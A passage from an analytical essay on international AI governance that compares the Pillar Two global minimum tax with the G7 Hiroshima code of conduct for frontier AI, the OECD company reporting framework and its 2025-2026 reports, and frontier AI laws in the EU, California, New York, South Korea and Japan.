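Tax competition without such a rule is close to a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains by undercutting the rest. The top-up tax removes that gain without a court or joint punishment. The EU passed a directive in December 2022, and by January 2025 the OECD counted 55 jurisdictions that had enacted or introduced legislation.

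The United States objected to the backstop rule, under which foreign governments could tax the low-taxed profits of American multinationals. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added section 899 to a large tax bill. It would have raised taxes on income from American assets held by people and companies from countries whose taxes the United States considered discriminatory. At least thirty countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, planned to have the backstop rule in place by the end of that year, and the threat of higher taxes worried them a good deal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *G7 statement on application of Pillar Two to US*.

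On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025) accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement. It excluded groups with an American parent from the income inclusion rule and the backstop, on both domestic and foreign profits, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. The G7 statement called the removal of section 899 "crucial", which leaves little doubt that the other six members got that removal in return.

All 147 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed to the arrangement in January 2026, as the OECD announced in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. Other countries can qualify if their own taxes are high enough, but the United States was the only one the OECD recognised at first, according to Taxmann's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax Package*. The exemption applies to fiscal years from 2026 onwards. The accounting firm EY (2026) explains that American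 groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them.

That last point preserves the minimum tax, but the exemption still weakens it. If the parent in the example is American and the haven has no top-up tax, no other country can collect the €10 million under Pillar Two, which leaves only the American minimum taxes. The haven can then gain again from keeping its taxes low, at least for American groups. The OECD's package makes some allowance for this through a later stocktake of whether competition is still fair.

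Governments will also start reviewing each other's minimum-tax laws. The first full reviews were due in the second half of 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report' ahead of G20 Finance Ministers* (2026). Pillar Two has therefore reached stage 4 in many countries, but it has a large gap.

### Which of the conditions exist for frontier AI

Two precedents can't establish a general law, but they differ in ways that plausibly explain the results.

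| | Money laundering | Pillar One | Pillar Two | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review with access | Yes, with visits by foreign officials | Never began | Review of laws only, due from late 2026 | None between rival governments |
| Cost of staying out | Yes, from banks and investors | None | Yes, from foreign tax offices, but no longer for US groups | Small and patchy |
| Consent of the powers that matter | Yes, including China | No, the United States is missing | Yes, at the price of an exemption | No binding commitment by both the United States and China |

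It seems to matter who enforces an agreement. Kenya and Nepal have no obvious government to retaliate against when banks cut off their customers, but the United States could easily identify which governments to threaten when foreign tax offices tried to tax American profits.

Review with access is the condition that AI agreements could most easily meet. The OECD already runs reviews on a large scale. Its *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) is the ninth annual check on a rule that makes the largest multinationals report where they earn profits and pay tax, and it covers 142 jurisdictions. Such reviews can have some effect even without pressure from banks. Members have examined 332 preferential tax regimes for harmful practices, and the countries concerned have abolished, or are abolishing, more than 40% of those regimes. The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework for AI developers,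 but that framework has no peer review.

Reviewing AI would be harder in one respect, because the evidence is more sensitive. FATF assessors mostly look at laws, case files and bank procedures, which a government can show to foreigners without much risk. A useful review of a frontier model involves testing what it can do, including in cyberattack or biology, and the results are valuable to a rival. A review of how each government supervises its own developers would reveal less and might be a more realistic start. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate companies' general-purpose models on the European market, but it doesn't open European, American or Chinese oversight to outside review.

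A private penalty is further off. Cloud providers, insurers and large business customers could in principle act as banks do and refuse to deal with a developer that skips its tests. Some customers may already do so. But banks refuse risky business largely because their regulators will fine them otherwise, and companies that buy AI services face no general penalty for using a model from an untested developer. They also have no equivalent of the grey list to consult. Several of the largest cloud providers build frontier models themselves or own stakes in firms that do, so they would be policing their competitors or their own investments. And once a developer has published a model's weights, anybody with enough hardware can run it, so cutting off the developer would not stop others from using the model.

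The consent of the major powers is the hardest condition to meet, and an AI agreement needs it from both the United States and China. In 1989 American banks and the dollar were so central to finance that the United States and its allies could set money-laundering standards first and leave other countries to adopt them later. No country has that position in AI, because American developers can do without Chinese customers and Chinese developers have a very large market at home.

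The G7 has asked little even of its own members on frontier AI. The finance ministers' May 2026 communiqué calls for "effective and timely implementation" of the FATF standards. On frontier AI, it reports that a group of cyber experts will map the risks and share more information "where appropriate". It doesn't provide for any review of what members do about those risks.

Pillar Two suggests that a coalition could still begin without the United States if its rules applied to every company in its markets. The EU can require testing from American developers, just as it taxed American groups, but it would then face the same American pressure. In August 2025, two months after the G7 conceded on the minimum tax, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hit American technology companies.

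## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its company reports

The Hiroshima code is the G7's most detailed guidance for companies that build frontier models. By the end of November 2026, organisations had published 60 reports on how they apply it, which makes it easier to track than most AI promises.

### From summit to code in five months

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI process (HAIP) when they met in the city in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a response to the rapid spread of generative AI. In late October the G7 agreed on an 11-point code for developers, which the European Commission (2023) published on 30 October as the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*. On 1 December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider package that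 combined the code with principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

The governments agreed on the text in five months, which is quick for an international text, partly because it left their own laws alone. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lets each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way, and it offers guidance "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". That made it acceptable to both the EU, which was then in the last weeks of negotiating its AI Act, and the United States, which relied mostly on voluntary promises by companies.

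### What the 11 actions contain

Under the code, organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems should:

1. test for risks and reduce them, before and after release;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them;
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information and report incidents;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
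6. protect their models from hackers, thieves and disloyal staff;
7. mark AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, where this is feasible;
8. prioritise research on safety and on risks to society;
9. prioritise AI that helps with problems such as climate change and health;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and use them;
11. manage the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

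Actions 1, 2 and 4 matter most for model evaluation and AI incidents. Under Action 1, developers should take appropriate measures to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". They should combine their own tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. They should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before release.

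The code also lists the risks to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city". The list was fairly bold for seven governments and the EU to agree on in 2023, and it is still relevant. Google, for example, later reported that it evaluates its models for self-proliferation and offensive cybersecurity.

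Action 2 is to "identify and mitigate vulnerabilities, and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse" after release. The G7 encourages developers to keep records of reported incidents and to consider paying outsiders who find weaknesses.

Action 4 begins "Work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents among organizations". Developers should share information, including evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, with each other, the public and "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" occur three times in this action.

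### What the code leaves out

The code sets no thresholds for which systems count as advanced, or for how bad a test result has to be before a developer should hold a model back. The closest it comes is a line in the preamble against developing or deploying AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and the developer decides which risks are substantial.

The Hiroshima code sets no deadline for reporting incidents and doesn't define an incident. A company could wait a year to tell the authorities about an incident and still comply with the code. It might also comply if it judged that telling them at all was inappropriate. The code recommends independent testing, but nobody is responsible for checking that the testing took place, and a company that ignores the code faces no penalty.

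These gaps occur where compliance would put a developer at a disadvantage. A laboratory that delays a model because of a worrying test may lose customers to one that doesn't. If it publishes details of a serious incident, it alone is embarrassed, while its competitors also learn from what happened. Both cases resemble the prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing on a list of risks is closer to a coordination problem, and the code is quite specific about those risks.

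The code's vagueness can be reasonably defended on capability thresholds. The G7 called the code a "living document" because the technology was moving fast, and a threshold written in October 2023 might have been useless within a year. The code could still have set a deadline for reporting incidents, since a rule such as "within 15 days" doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

### The OECD questionnaire

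The G7 promised in the code to work on "monitoring tools and mechanisms". Its digital ministers took this up at Trento in March 2024, and a G7 working group then asked the OECD to design a monitoring mechanism, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD tested a draft reporting framework with 20 organisations in 10 countries between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. It launched the final version on 7 February 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris.

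The first version of the framework had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI content. Companies could answer at any length and write about one model or the whole firm. The OECD then published the answers in full.

The OECD monitors these reports only in a limited sense. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they don't verify the substance of the answers. The company itself attests that its answers are accurate.

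The rules include one small penalty. The OECD lists the names and logos of reporting organisations under a "HAIP Brand", and may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting or whose conduct turns out to contradict its report. The OECD doesn't check conduct, so someone else would have to discover the contradiction. Removal would also do much less damage than being put on the FATF's grey list, because no bank or regulator treats the HAIP Brand as a condition of doing business.

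### The first round, and why the counts differ

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, pledged to file first reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The deadline was 15 April 2025. All 13 published reports, which is a good record for a voluntary scheme. Twelve were online by 23 April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October.

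Published accounts of the first round give the total as 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports. The publication dates in the OECD's public table explain all four figures.

| Date in 2025 | Reports published so far | Where the figure appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 April | 19 | The first batch |
| 28 May | 20 | The OECD's analysis of September 2025 |
| 18 November | 24 | Bogen and colleagues |
| 29 December | 25 | The OECD's later pages |

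The 25th report came from Infosys, an Indian IT company, after Bogen and colleagues had finished counting. The September analysis covered 20 reports, according to its abstract. Some OECD pages now say it covered all 25, which can't be right because five of them appeared after September.

### Three companies on one question

In question 4f of the first questionnaire, the OECD asked whether and how companies share information about incidents with relevant stakeholders "as appropriate", and whether they also report incidents publicly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all answered in April 2025.

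Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. Anthropic also says it has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.

In its report of the same title (2025), OpenAI says it shares information "when appropriate" by contacting customers and partners directly, making legally required disclosures, posting publicly about incidents with a broader impact, and working with researchers on voluntary projects. It says it weighs transparency against security and confidentiality when deciding how much to disclose.

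Google answers, in its own report under that title (2025), that it has described incidents on its blog, with a link to one example, and on Google Cloud Service Health, a status page for its cloud services. Google also mentions the Frontier Model Forum agreement that Anthropic cites, in an answer to the previous question.

None of the three gives a number of incidents, a time limit for disclosure, or a clear test for deciding which incidents to disclose. Readers therefore can't tell how many serious incidents the companies had. The OECD didn't ask for a number, and it tells companies to leave confidential and sensitive material out of their reports. Public reports shouldn't describe vulnerabilities that someone could still exploit, but a company could publish a yearly count by type of incident without helping an attacker much.

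The answers on testing give more details that an outsider could check. OpenAI reported that more than 100 external testers, with backgrounds in 29 countries, examined GPT-4o before its launch, and that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes. Google described how outside groups, including a government body, designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5.

Much of this was already public, however. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o came from the model's system card, which describes what the model can do and how the company tested it. Anthropic relied on existing material even more, referring readers to its Transparency Hub in 36 of its 39 answers. A company can keep such a site more current than a yearly report, but it can also rewrite the pages at any time, so there is no fixed record of what Anthropic told the OECD in 2025.

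### What readers could learn from the reports

When the OECD (2025) announced its September 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, it said that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The evidence was 20 reports that organisations had written about themselves and nobody had verified. This supports the weaker claim that these organisations say they are taking such steps.

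The OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* also found that organisations worried about different risks and evaluated them in different ways. Larger technology firms were further ahead on systemic risks, which could spread through a whole economy or society. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed some of the variation to the questionnaire's loose format. Hersey also noticed that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If it did influence them, at least part of the conduct in the reports is a response to binding law.

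Bogen and colleagues make the most thorough criticism. They read the 24 reports available in November 2025, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and collected 110 survey responses. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models, so it was often impossible to compare two companies on the same question.

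They also found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would show whether the programmes worked. Most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Part of the problem was that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without revealing much.

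They also observed that some developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) gave less detail than smaller firms and relied on links to their own policies, which is especially awkward for a framework about advanced AI. These developers face the most public scrutiny and have the most staff to write reports.

The survey is the weakest part of the study. About half of respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the result probably overstates awareness among AI workers generally. Their reading of the reports is more reliable because anyone can repeat it. They are also not hostile critics. They call the framework a significant advance, and one of them had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund the Brookings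 Institution, which published it.

Their main recommendation is to revisit the balance between flexibility and uniformity. More uniform reports would make it easier for customers to compare developers, which would help those with strong safety practices and hurt those with weak ones. Bogen and colleagues report that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations and heard objections to a proposal for scoring the reports. The scheme is voluntary and weaker companies can stop filing, so the OECD can't push comparison very far without losing some of the reports that outsiders most need.

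### Version 2.0

The OECD's revised questionnaire, launched on 28 May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, addresses several of these complaints. Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems others have built) now focus on the questions that fit their role (OECD, 2026). Several questions combine tick-boxes with space for a description, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice.

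The new version also has questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model itself. These figures would have been hard to extract from the essays of 2025.

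They are still counts of what organisations claim. The tick-boxes address the complaint about comparison but not the one about verification. As a modest remedy, Bogen and colleagues had suggested that companies mark which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, and give the auditor's name and findings.

Version 2.0 was also meant to attract small and medium-sized firms. That makes sense for spreading good habits through the whole industry, but it is a distraction for frontier safety, because a ten-person firm that adapts somebody else's model can't test that model for dangerous capabilities the way its developer can.

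### Pledges and reports in 2026

At the launch, the OECD listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report with the new form. The list included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. It also included Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which had filed a report in 2025.

The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. Only about 20 of them came from organisations on the pledge list. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, had pledged but not yet reported by the end of November. The pledge set no deadline, so they haven't broken it, and the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. But organisations were clearly slower to follow through than in 2025, when 12 of 13 companies reported within about a week of the deadline.

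About ten of the 31 reports came from organisations that hadn't pledged anything, including Anthropic and the Japanese companies NTT and Hitachi. Other organisations pledged but didn't report, so a pledge was a poor guide to who would report.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and apparently Google have filed in both rounds, and they make up a substantial share of Western frontier developers. Meta and xAI have never filed, nor has any Chinese developer. The other companies in the October batch have little to do with frontier models. They include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers.

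French organisations filed nine of the 31 reports, up from none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so its efforts to recruit companies probably explain most of the increase. If so, participation could fall when the United States takes over the presidency in 2027.

The four frontier developers also missed the reporting deadline. The OECD requires organisations to report at least every 12 months. All four filed their first reports in April 2025, but the OECD received no report on the new form until June 2026. The lapse is minor because the OECD was redesigning the questionnaire for part of that time, but it suggests that the 12-month rule is not strict.

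### Who may report, and who supports the code

An organisation can report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD, adheres to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, or belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that now works jointly with the OECD. China meets none of these conditions, so a developer based there can't take part. Its subsidiary in Paris or Tokyo might qualify, but the subsidiary's report wouldn't necessarily cover how the parent company tests its models in China.

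Eligibility depends on adherence to the OECD recommendation. China accepted the G20's version of the OECD principles, but endorsing that G20 annex does not count as adherence. This is slightly odd, since the G7 describes its code as building on the OECD principles.

The G7 has tried to widen support for the code through two other groups. Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members back the aims of the process. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 member countries and one region in January 2026. By March the group had 66 countries, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The Partners' Community consists of companies and international organisations that help those governments apply the code and encourage developers to report. It grew from 27 members to 38 between the same two counts.

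Membership of the Friends Group requires little of a government and does not make its companies eligible to report. Bogen and colleagues list 13 member countries whose organisations are ineligible, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They think the EU's adherence to the OECD recommendation may be enough to make organisations eligible in three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. China was not a member of the group at that time.

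Bogen and colleagues suggest that the Friends Group's members go beyond expressing support and treat a good report as an advantage when they buy AI systems or award funding. That would give companies a commercial reason to file reports, which is roughly how the money-laundering standards gained their force. But it would reward good conduct only if members could tell whether a well-written report reflected what the company actually did, which again requires verification.

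### How far the code has got

The code clearly reached stage 1 of the five-stage scale in October 2023, when the G7 agreed on the text, and stage 2 in April 2025, when companies reported their conduct.

Whether it changed anyone's conduct (stage 3) is much less certain. Participants told the OECD that preparing a report helped them internally, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites better coordination and capacity-building in its account of the *Reporting Framework*. Bogen and colleagues add that the process can help a firm find gaps in its policies and clarify who is responsible for what. These benefits are real but modest. For example, a company may discover while writing its report that it has nobody assigned to handle incidents.

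There is no comparable evidence that the code caused more testing or made any developer delay a model. The largest developers were already doing much of what the code recommends. Google has published yearly reports on responsible AI since 2019, and OpenAI's report lists system cards for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4, both released before the Hiroshima summit. It would be better evidence if a frontier developer adopted a new test, or began to disclose incidents, because the questionnaire had exposed a gap. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD encourage companies to describe how their practices have changed over time and whether the framework was the reason. These answers would still be self-reported, but outsiders could compare them with earlier reports.

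Stage 4 is uncertain too, because several later laws resemble parts of the code but may have other origins.

Stage 5 requires practice that authorities in rival jurisdictions can use. American and European companies now answer the same questions, which makes their practices a bit easier to compare. But the OECD warns that a report "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". OpenAI can't submit its report to a European regulator in place of what EU law requires. The reports also don't contain test results in a form that another government could rely on.

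The framework doesn't yet include China, and Chinese developers can't currently file reports under it. The OECD could open it to companies from any country that endorsed the G20 principles, which would let Chinese developers file without their government joining anything. They might still not want to answer to a body that China doesn't belong to.

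## Whether the Hiroshima code became law

In the 26 months after the G7 published the Hiroshima code, the EU, South Korea, Japan, California and New York all adopted AI laws that overlap with it. The laws and the code are easiest to compare on evaluating risks before release, protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and telling the public what the developer found. The code seems to have had little influence on most of these laws. It had the most influence on Japan's, which has no fines.

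### Five laws

The thresholds below count the calculations that a developer uses to train a model.

| | Who is covered | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with safety duties for the most advanced (by default, from 10²⁵ operations) | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
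| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same developers, if they offer their models in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
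| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses, with safety duties from 10²⁶ operations | The science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Businesses that develop or use AI | The government can investigate and advise, but not fine | None | Fully since September 2025 |

The penalties differ widely. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU up to €600 million. California could fine it $1 million for each violation. South Korea's fine would be negligible for a company that size, and its government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

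The EU delayed part of its AI Act in 2026, but not the part about frontier models. Amendments pushed back the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. They include demanding documents, testing models, ordering developers to reduce risks, and imposing fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

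The European Commission doesn't seem in a hurry to fine anyone. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It may also be short of staff. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

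The two American state laws face a different threat, which is federal preemption. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House later called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. The same law firm wrote in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (April 2026) that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The executive order can't override state laws by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that. SB 53 already has a clause that yields to any federal law that preempts it.

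### What the laws require

| | Evaluation before release | Security of weights | Public transparency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima code | Test internally and with outsiders | Protect models from theft and insiders | Publish what systems can and cannot do |
| EU | Assess the risks fully, and release only if they are acceptable | Meet a security goal set against named kinds of attacker | Publish a summary of training data, and in some cases of safety documents |
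| California and New York | Follow a framework that the developer writes itself | Explain how the developer secures unreleased weights | Publish the framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model |
| South Korea | Identify, assess and reduce risks, and report to the ministry | No specific duty | Tell users about AI and label its output |
| Japan | Recommended in guidelines | Recommended in guidelines | Recommended in guidelines |

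The EU has by far the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (those large enough to affect the whole EU market or society), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties are fairly general, and the details come from a separate code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. This code is also voluntary, but the Act is binding, so a developer that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

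*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure for a new model. The developer lists the risks and draws up scenarios for each. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and the developer must leave a safety margin. If the risks aren't acceptable, it can't release the model until it has reduced them and repeated the assessment.

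Before release, the developer also sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision. The report has to include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is much more than companies put in their Hiroshima reports. The developer still sets the tiers, but it has to defend them to a regulator that can test the model and order changes.

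SB 53 imposes much lighter requirements. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must explain in it what thresholds they use and how they review test results before releasing a model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a developer that writes a weak framework has only weak duties.

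But the developer does have to follow whatever it has published, and it can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of the Hiroshima reports. A company that tells the OECD it tests its models in a certain way, and then doesn't, risks losing a logo on a website, whereas the attorney general can sue if it publishes the same claim in its Californian framework.

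Developers following the EU's code of practice must decide which attackers, including insiders, they need to stop from stealing model weights, and choose their defences accordingly. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. That makes sense because a thief would gain little, but each better open model then exempts some closed models. In California, a large developer only has to describe and follow its own practices for securing unreleased weights.

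California does better than the EU on public transparency. Under the EU's rules, developers send most of their safety evidence to the AI Office and publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. California requires publication with every new frontier model, but gives the state no general right to test the model or see the full results, so its regulators can learn less than the EU's.

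New York has largely copied California's law, SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a tougher bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and the result "closely tracks" SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. Unlike California's law, New York's creates an office that can write further rules. It also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

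### Where the duties came from

At least three things could explain why these laws resemble the code. Legislators may have copied the code, legislators and the G7 may both have copied what leading companies were already doing, or the same experts may have advised everyone involved. These explanations can all be partly true, and the evidence differs by jurisdiction.

Japan, which led the Hiroshima process, has the clearest link to the code. Under its business guidelines of April 2024, developers of advanced AI should follow the code. The AI Promotion Act, passed a year later, directs the government to issue guidelines in keeping with international norms, and the government adopted these guidelines in December 2025. The code entered Japanese policy almost intact because Japan left it voluntary. The Act only requires businesses to cooperate with government policy, and companies face no penalty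 for ignoring the guidelines.

The timing weakens the claim that EU law copied the code, and at least some of the influence ran from the EU to the G7. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on developers of foundation models, including testing for foreseeable risks before release. The G7 agreed its code more than four months later. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) says that the code would "complement, at international level" the rules the EU was already finalising, and quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, calling the G7 texts "reflecting EU values". The Commission had also surveyed interested parties that October to inform its own position in the G7 talks, according to its *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*.

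The G7 text could also have had some influence on the EU's rules. EU negotiators settled the final duties for the most advanced models in December 2023, a few weeks after the G7 text appeared, and the Commission knew that text well. Article 56 of the Act also instructs drafters of codes of practice to take international approaches into account. But when the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains this instruction, its examples are standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations. The ten recitals of the final code's safety chapter, where an acknowledgement would be expected, don't mention Hiroshima either.

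California's law, SB 53, does not mention the Hiroshima code, and neither does the committee analysis of the bill. According to the analysis, the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". SB 1047 was a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the working group was a panel of experts he set up afterwards.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives company practice as a reason for the law. It finds that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" the publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what the company and many other frontier developers already did. The law lets a developer meet its reporting duty with a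 system card, which the large companies were already publishing.

The wording also supports this explanation. SB 53 refers to securing "unreleased model weights", a phrase also found in the pledges seven American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, three months before the Hiroshima code. The G7 text mentions securing model weights but doesn't specify unreleased ones. The matching phrase is only a clue, but it suggests that the Californian law and the code share a source, rather than that the law derives from the code.

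There is good evidence of shared experts, but it mostly connects California with the EU. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair who helped draft the EU's code of practice, was also a lead author of the Californian working group's report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired another EU drafting group, led the International AI Safety Report, which the Californian committee used for its account of the risks. This could explain why a developer can write one document for both places. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced a sample safety framework whose contents it traces to the EU's code of practice, SB 53 and best practice. But government officials negotiated the Hiroshima code, so these overlaps are weak evidence about its influence.

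It is harder to tell whether South Korea's law drew on the Hiroshima code. The law requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle, which is very close to the first action in the code. South Korea isn't in the G7, but it belongs to the OECD and supports the Hiroshima process. But the law's wording is also standard in writing on AI risk, and the South Korean legislature had been working on AI bills since well before 2023.

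Company practice therefore best explains the two American laws, and the EU was mostly following its own earlier plans. The G7's text may have helped governments settle on the same subjects, but nobody has shown that any of the fines in force today would not exist without it. The evidence is stronger that an older soft-law text influenced legislation, since SB 53 defines an AI model in almost exactly the words the OECD chose for an AI system in 2023.

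### Whether voluntary codes delay legislation

Critics worry that voluntary codes make binding law less likely. A government that has endorsed a code can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies can ask legislators to wait to see whether it works. In June 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomed the Hiroshima process as progress but told the G7 that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and asked its leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law.

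The best evidence for the critics comes from the EU, where three G7 governments used the Hiroshima code as an argument against a law. In November 2023, within weeks of agreeing the code, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the planned binding rules for foundation models with "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. They suggested that these codes could follow the principles from the Hiroshima process, with no sanctions at first.

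They failed, and the Act that emerged in December contained binding duties and fines. South Korea, California and New York have since legislated as well. A voluntary code clearly doesn't prevent legislation, although we can't know whether some of these laws would have come sooner without one. The most obvious delay is Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill targeted the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he didn't cite voluntary codes as a reason.

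Voluntary practice can also make a law easier to pass. Once the large developers publish safety frameworks, they lose little from a requirement to do so, and they gain if their competitors have to do the same. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, warning that without it developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Those incentives create another prisoner's dilemma, and Anthropic was asking for a penalty that would apply to itself as well as its competitors.

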